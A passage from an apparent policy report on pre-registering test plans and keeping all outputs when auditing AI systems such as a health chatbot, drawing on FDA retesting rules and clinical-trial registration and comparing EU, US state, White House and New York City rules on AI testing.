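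A firm that gets a failing result first investigates whether the laboratory made an error. It may invalidate the result only if it observed and documented an event that can reasonably explain it, such as a spilled solution. It must set the maximum number of retests in writing beforehand and may not change that number in response to the results. If the firm finds no error, it reports the failing result with the passing ones and considers all of them when deciding whether to release the batch. The FDA's *Data Integrity and Compliance With Drug CGMP* (2018) explains that even a properly invalidated result stays in the batch record, together with the investigation that justified invalidating it.

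The FDA also warns against using an average to hide a failing result. Suppose a drug must contain 90% to 110% of the stated dose. A first test gives 89%, and two retests give 90% and 91%. The average is 90%, which would pass, but the retests tend to confirm that the batch is weak. Results of 80%, 85% and 105% have the same average, but they vary too much to be reliable. In both cases the firm has to judge the batch by the individual results.

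The rules leave some room for judgment. In one of the FDA's examples, a first test gives 89.5% and seven retests give between 98.8% and 99.1%. The firm finds no laboratory error and no sign of a production problem. After a full investigation, it might conclude that the first result did not reflect the quality of the batch and release the batch.

An auditor of a chatbot can't use this reasoning. Seven retests of a well-mixed sample all measure the same quantity, so their close agreement is evidence that the first test went wrong. But a chatbot that answers a question about doses unsafely one time in eight would often give seven safe answers after an unsafe one, so the safe answers don't show that the unsafe one was a measurement error, and users would still receive unsafe answers. The test of whether every tablet in a batch contains the same amount of medicine is a closer comparison. That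 test is meant to measure variation, and the FDA does not allow statistical outlier tests for it at all, because an extreme value may be an accurate result from an uneven product.

The checker should look in the ledger for questions with more than one answer, and count the first answer that contained any text. An auditor may discard an answer only because of a documented fault in the audit's own equipment, such as a browser that sent the wrong question. The discarded answer stays in the ledger with the explanation.

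The FDA's documents set out rules but do not measure how well the rules work. They give no figures for how often firms tested into compliance before the rules or do so now.

### Does registration change what researchers report?

In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined 55 large heart trials of drugs and dietary supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). They chose trials with budgets above $500,000 a year because researchers publish the results of nearly all trials that large. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 onwards, only 2 (8%) did. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication, but none of the earlier ones.

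Kaplan and Irvin also found that in 12 of the 25 later trials, the treatment had a significant benefit on a heart-related measure other than the main outcome. If researchers had been free to choose their main outcome afterwards, they might have presented many of these trials as successes. This is direct evidence that the opportunity for selection existed, though it doesn't prove that the earlier researchers took it.

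The comparison cannot show that registration caused the drop, as Kaplan and Irvin acknowledge. None of the earlier trials were registered and all of the later ones were, so anything else that changed around 2000 could also explain it. Kaplan and Irvin could rule out some alternatives. For example, about the same share of trials compared the treatment with a placebo in both periods (60% and 64%). But ordinary heart care had improved, which makes it harder for a new treatment to show an added benefit, and the institute had become more closely involved in running the trials.

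The earlier and later trials in their tables also differed in what they measured. The main outcome was something like blood pressure, weight or the state of an artery in 16 of the 30 earlier trials, but in only 4 of the 25 later ones. A drug can often change such measures more easily than it can prevent deaths. This difference does not account for the drop, because among the trials that measured deaths or events such as heart attacks and strokes, 7 of 14 earlier ones found a benefit, compared with 1 of 21 later ones.

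Psychology has a similar contrast. In a registered report, a journal reviews the plan and decides whether to publish the study before anyone knows the results. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 registered reports with 152 ordinary papers that tested a hypothesis. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports. Scheel and colleagues suggest that less selective publication, fewer false positives or both plausibly explain part of the difference. But researchers chose the format themselves and may have used registered reports for ideas they were less sure of.

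A registered report fixes the plan and also guarantees publication whatever the result. Registration alone may achieve much less. When psychologists matched 193 registered studies, excluding registered reports, with 193 similar unregistered ones, the average share of positive results was almost the same (69% and 68%), though the registered studies had larger samples. Vaccaro takes the early evidence as a sign that registration is working, but the case is stronger for registered reports than for registration alone. In an audit, the equivalent guarantee is the clause in the agreement that commits the auditor to publish the result whatever it is.

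### What carries over to audits of AI systems

None of these comparisons assigned registration at random, so they do not establish how much registration would change the results of AI audits. The reason to expect some effect is that reporting the best of several runs tends to exaggerate results in any field.

Repeating an AI study, however, costs far less than repeating a clinical trial. Vaccaro discusses an objection by the economist John Horton and colleagues, who see little benefit in registering an experiment that costs $1 and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that the low cost makes registration more necessary, because researchers can search for a convenient result without anyone noticing. Both points have some merit. A registration date is weaker evidence when a study is this quick and inexpensive to run, so an AI audit has to rely more on its ledger than a clinical trial does.

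The ledger also gives an AI audit an advantage over a medical study. Someone outside the audit can read all 2,940 of the chatbot's saved answers and score them again, whereas nobody can go back and measure the blood pressure of a patient from 1985.

The clearest lesson from medicine is that registering a plan does not make people follow it. Goldacre and colleagues checked 67 trials published in five leading medical journals over six weeks in late 2015. All five journals endorsed a standard that requires papers to report every registered outcome and declare any change, yet 58 of the trials (87%) had discrepancies. The papers correctly reported 76% of the registered main outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones, and they added 365 outcomes without declaring them as new. The project measured only whether papers followed the standard, so it doesn't show how many conclusions were wrong. Goldacre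 and colleagues also cite an earlier review of such comparisons, which found that switching outcomes favored statistically significant results in about half of the trials where researchers could tell.

Goldacre and colleagues reported the discrepancies to the journals in a letter about each of the 58 trials. The journals published only 23 of the letters, with a median delay of 99 days, and two journals rejected every letter. Some editors replied that they used their own judgment about which outcomes to report.

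Someone who finds a problem in an audit of an AI system often has no journal to write to. Staufer and colleagues want every audit report to include contact details and a way to request corrections. The health chatbot's first auditor could promise in the protocol to publish any correction request next to the report within 14 days, with a reply. If the second firm had made the same promise, anyone who read its figure of 0.4% would also see the checker's upper limit of 2.4%.

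## What laws and voluntary agreements require

The health chatbot's auditor chose to register a protocol and keep every output. As of December 2026, none of the main European or American rules on AI testing requires both, though some come close to requiring one. The rules differ on whether the tester must commit to a plan beforehand, whether anyone must keep all the outputs and for how long, who may query the system independently, and whether bad results must be disclosed.

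### The EU's rules for high-risk systems

The AI Act's heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or assesses borrowers. A dose chatbot could also count as high-risk if EU law treats it as a medical device. Providers do not have to meet these duties yet. An amending regulation postponed them by 16 months for standalone systems, to 2 December 2027, as Mills (2026) reported in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*. Providers of AI built into regulated products have until August 2028.

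Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires providers to test high-risk systems against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". A provider that chose its pass criteria after seeing the results would violate this requirement. But the provider only has to record the threshold in its own files, so an inspector may have no independent proof that it was set before the results were seen.

The EU AI Act is stricter about real-world trials held before a system goes on sale. Under Article 60, the provider must submit a test plan to a national regulator for approval and enter the trial in an EU database. This amounts to pre-registration, except that the public can't read the entry unless the provider agrees.

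The EU AI Act has separate record-keeping rules for logs of a system in use and records of tests. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to log events automatically while they operate, so that investigators can trace malfunctions. Under Article 19, providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws set a different period. These logs don't cover testing before launch, so a provider that ran its safety test ten times and reported only the best run could still hand over complete logs of use. An auditor's queries through the system's public website might appear in the logs, but the provider could normally delete them after six months, so the auditor would still need a contract that sets a longer period.

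Article 18 of the EU AI Act requires providers to keep their technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market. Under Annex IV, this documentation includes "test logs and all test reports dated and signed by the responsible persons". The word "all" should stop a provider from discarding an unfavorable report. However, the Act doesn't define a test log, so a provider could argue that a table of scores is enough, or that an abandoned run never produced a report.

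Often nobody outside the company will see these records before launch. The Act lists eight groups of standalone high-risk uses. For seven of them, including hiring, education and credit, Article 43 lets the provider assess itself by checking its own quality system and documentation under Annex VI. Of the eight, only biometric systems, such as face recognition, may need assessment by a notified body, mainly when official technical standards do not exist or the provider has not fully applied them. Annex VII lets that body examine the test data, demand more evidence, and run its own tests if the provider's are inadequate. Medical devices and other regulated products follow their own assessment procedures, which often involve a notified body.

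A provider that learns its system on the market is dangerous must inform regulators, but it does not have to publish a failed test.

### General-purpose models and the code of practice

The Act's rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind most chatbots, already apply. Article 55 requires providers of models that pose "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones, to evaluate those models with state-of-the-art protocols and to document attempts to make them misbehave. It doesn't require providers to deposit an evaluation plan in advance.

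Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. It may do so if a company's documents are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission can demand access to the model through a programming interface or to its source code, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine a company that refuses. The article does not give researchers or journalists a right to query the model, and it does not cover a health chatbot that another company builds on the model. None of the American rules gives a public body a comparable right to query a model.

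Companies can use a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, to show that they meet their duties. Signatories keep descriptions and results of their evaluations for at least ten years. They also send the Commission a report on each model that includes at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from every relevant evaluation. Five outputs can show an official what a test was like, but they are too few to confirm the rate of unsafe answers. If 2% of answers are unsafe, five random ones will all be safe about 90% of the time (0.98^5). The Commission's right to ask for a larger random sample is more useful, because a company can't supply one unless it has kept the outputs.

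The code also commits signatories to use independent outside evaluators, except in some cases, such as when a company has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. Signatories commit to publishing a summary of their reports only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The two laws require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. Their main duties apply to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models with more than 10^26 calculations. The laws cover catastrophic risks, such as a single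 incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, so they don't apply to a chatbot that gives dangerous dose advice to one person at a time.

Both laws require large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results, and to disclose to what extent outside evaluators took part. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details but must keep the unredacted information for five years. The retention requirement covers what the companies wrote in their documents but not the model outputs behind them. Neither law requires developers to register a test plan or let outsiders query a model.

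New York nearly had a stronger rule. The version that the governor signed in December 2025 required developers to record their tests and results in enough detail for a third party to replicate them, according to National Law Review. An amendment signed in March 2026 repealed that text, and its replacement, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, does not include this requirement. The original rule also covered only the tests "used" to assess a model, so a company could have left out runs with bad results by claiming that it never used them.

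The replacement forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. Publishing the best of ten runs as a typical result might break this rule, but nobody could tell without seeing the other nine. Large developers must also follow their own published frameworks. A company that promised in its framework to register its tests and keep every output could face a penalty of up to $1 million for breaking the promise, and up to $3 million for a repeat violation. These penalties make such a promise more credible, but they also give companies a reason to leave it out of their frameworks.

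Illinois requires an outside audit, which the California and New York laws do not, as Latham & Watkins note in *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year from January 2028. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor reports its methods and any material deviation from the law's requirements. The developer must publish the report within 30 days, with redactions, even if the findings are unfavorable.

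The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law and its own framework, and may never test a model. The act gives the auditor access to "materials" but doesn't mention queries. It also lets the developer restrict note-taking, stop the auditor from copying or keeping anything, and require the auditor to work on the developer's premises. The developer keeps the full report for as long as a model is deployed plus five years, but the evidence behind it may exist only in the developer's files. If someone later disputes a finding, the auditor may be unable to produce the evidence for it.

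Other states are deciding who may audit AI systems. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes two new California laws. SB 813 tells a state agency to convene working groups on standards for auditing organizations. AB 1405 sets up a public registry and bars unregistered people and firms from conducting AI audits. Virginia has ordered a study of licensing. The California working groups could include pre-registration and full output retention in their standards without a new statute.

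### The White House accord

Federal commitments are voluntary. On 29 September 2026, leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump. Trump called it morally binding, but it creates no legal duties. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the accord's four layers: controls on the models, an internal team that checks the controls, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives the reports.

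The companies have agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The companies could settle the standards in January, before the auditors test anything, but the accord doesn't require that order.

The pledge also leaves undefined who qualifies as an auditor and what counts as independence, as Desai (2026) argues in *Schellman CEO*. A company could keep its pledge by hiring a firm to examine a narrow set of controls and report privately to the board.

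A separate executive order, signed in June, lets the government vet advanced models for national security risks for up to a month before release. Newsday reported that developers can choose whether to take part. In September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) still asked the administration to publish the framework for these reviews. Until it is public, outsiders can't tell whether it requires test plans to be set in advance or outputs to be kept.

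### New York City's audits of hiring software

The rule with the longest track record is New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023. It bars employers from using software that largely decides whom to hire or promote unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and notify applicants.

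The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. The ratio is the group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. If the software selects 80 of 200 men (40%) and 60 of 200 women (30%), the ratio for women is 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so the employer may publish 0.75 and keep using the software.

The auditor normally works from records of past decisions supplied by the employer or the software's vendor, and does not need to query the software. The city's rules allow an auditor to pool records from several employers. Suppose one employer's ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.75, and the other employers together selected 400 of 1,000 men and 390 of 1,000 women. With all the records pooled, the rates are 40% for men and 37.5% for women, a ratio of 0.94. The first employer may publish the pooled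 ratio if it contributed its records. Both ratios are correct, but the auditor doesn't have to register in advance which employers, jobs or months to include.

The individual records stay private, but the published summary must give the source of the data, the number of applicants, the selection rate and impact ratio for each group, and the number of people left out because their sex or race is unknown. A reader can use that last number to work out limits on the true ratio, as for an audit with missing outputs.

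Few employers publish audit reports or notices to applicants. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers, where they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The other employers were not necessarily breaking the law, because employers judge for themselves whether their software falls under it, and outsiders can't see what software they use. An employer that gets a bad result can also stop using the software, or decide that a human makes the decisions, and then has nothing to publish.

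New York City did little to check whether companies were complying. The New York State Comptroller's *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025) reports that the responsible department relied on complaints and received only two in about two years. The department reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline about automated hiring software did not reach the right department.

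### The rules compared

| Rules | Plan fixed beforehand? | All test outputs kept? | Who may query independently? | Bad results disclosed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (most duties from December 2027) | Metrics and thresholds, in the provider's own files | Not expressly. Test logs and all test reports for 10 years | Regulators, and notified bodies for some systems | To regulators, if a system on the market is dangerous |
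| EU AI Act and code of practice, general-purpose models | No deposit required | Not expressly. Under the code, evaluation descriptions and results for 10 years | The Commission and its experts. Under the code, outside evaluators | To the Commission, with a public summary in some cases |
| California SB 53, and New York RAISE Act from January 2027 | No | No. Unredacted versions of published documents for 5 years | Nobody | In summary, for catastrophic risks |
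| Illinois act (audits from January 2028) | No | No. Full audit report for the model's deployment plus 5 years | No express right, though the auditor sees materials | Yes, in a redacted report |
| White House accord | No | No | An external auditor, on terms the company accepts | To a board committee |
| New York City Local Law 144 | No | No. The summary stays online until 6 months after last use | Nobody. The auditor analyzes records | Yes, if the employer uses the software |

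### Should registration and retention be compulsory?

A provider that expects to fail an audit can decline to register, so a voluntary system will mostly attract providers that expect to pass. Providers that disclose their failures may also look worse than rivals that conceal them. A legal duty to register and disclose failures would, in principle, remove both problems.

Medicine shows that compliance can fall far short of what the law requires. A 2007 US law requires the sponsors of many clinical trials to report results to a public registry, usually within a year of completion. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, checked 4,209 trials that were due to report. Only 41% had met the deadline, and 64% had reported at all. The law allowed fines of $10,000 a day, but the authorities had not imposed any.

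Even so, the researchers could calculate those percentages because the registry listed the trials. Wright and colleagues could not do the same for hiring software because New York City keeps no list of the tools in use. Compulsory registration would at least let outsiders count the audits whose results were never reported, even if the authorities took no action.

The most common objection is the cost to small firms. Mills cites a Commission estimate in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (2026) that complying with the Act's high-risk rules costs €23,850 to €40,400 per system. Vera Lúcia Raposo argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the Act demands too much of such systems and that the recent amendments only delayed the problem. But ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* notes that the amendments also simplify some duties for smaller organizations.

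But registration and retention add little to the cost of an audit. The health chatbot's auditor can register for free, and storing a gigabyte of text and screenshots for ten years costs less than three dollars at the price used earlier, though records of agents cost more. The two pharmacists' scoring takes 195 hours, or €9,750 at an assumed €50 an hour, and the auditor would have to pay for it even if neither safeguard were used. The cost objection is therefore much stronger against compulsory audits than against requiring people who already run audits to register a plan and keep all the outputs.

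Another objection is that the science is too young for fixed rules. CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) warns that premature rules can entrench ineffective policies, but adds that delay could leave society exposed to serious risks. A law could largely avoid the problem of premature rules by requiring auditors to write down whichever test they choose, rather than prescribing one test. The resulting records would also help researchers learn which tests work. Companies might file plans too vague to constrain them, so a regulator would have to reject plans that a stranger could not carry out.

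If a company has to keep every output from every internal experiment, and a court can later demand them, its staff may test less or avoid looking for embarrassing failures. A broad retention duty can also override users' privacy, as the order to preserve ChatGPT's outputs did.

Many of the people and groups arguing about these rules have a stake in them. Desai recommends accredited AI assurance and runs Schellman, which sells it. The law firms that explain the statutes also advise companies on complying with them. The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, gave input on the Illinois bill and testified on the California ones. One contributor to *Trust but Verify* has since joined Anthropic, and another has joined OpenAI.

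Both companies supported the Illinois bill, according to the Daily Herald. MultiState reports in *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* that OpenAI has also endorsed the three state laws as the basis for a de facto national standard. Uniform rules are cheaper for a large company than a different set in every state, and these rules require it to keep few test records. The Illinois audit applies only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, so a wish to burden small rivals probably doesn't explain the companies' support.

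The case for legal requirements is strongest when a company cites a test result publicly or uses it to satisfy a regulator. A law could require the company to register its plan before such a test and keep every output for a fixed period, while exempting exploratory work. The health chatbot's provider could then experiment freely, but it could not advertise a 1% unsafe rate without a registered test and a complete record to support it. The provider could still run the test privately before registering it, so regulators would also need the power to draw new questions and put them to the chatbot themselves.
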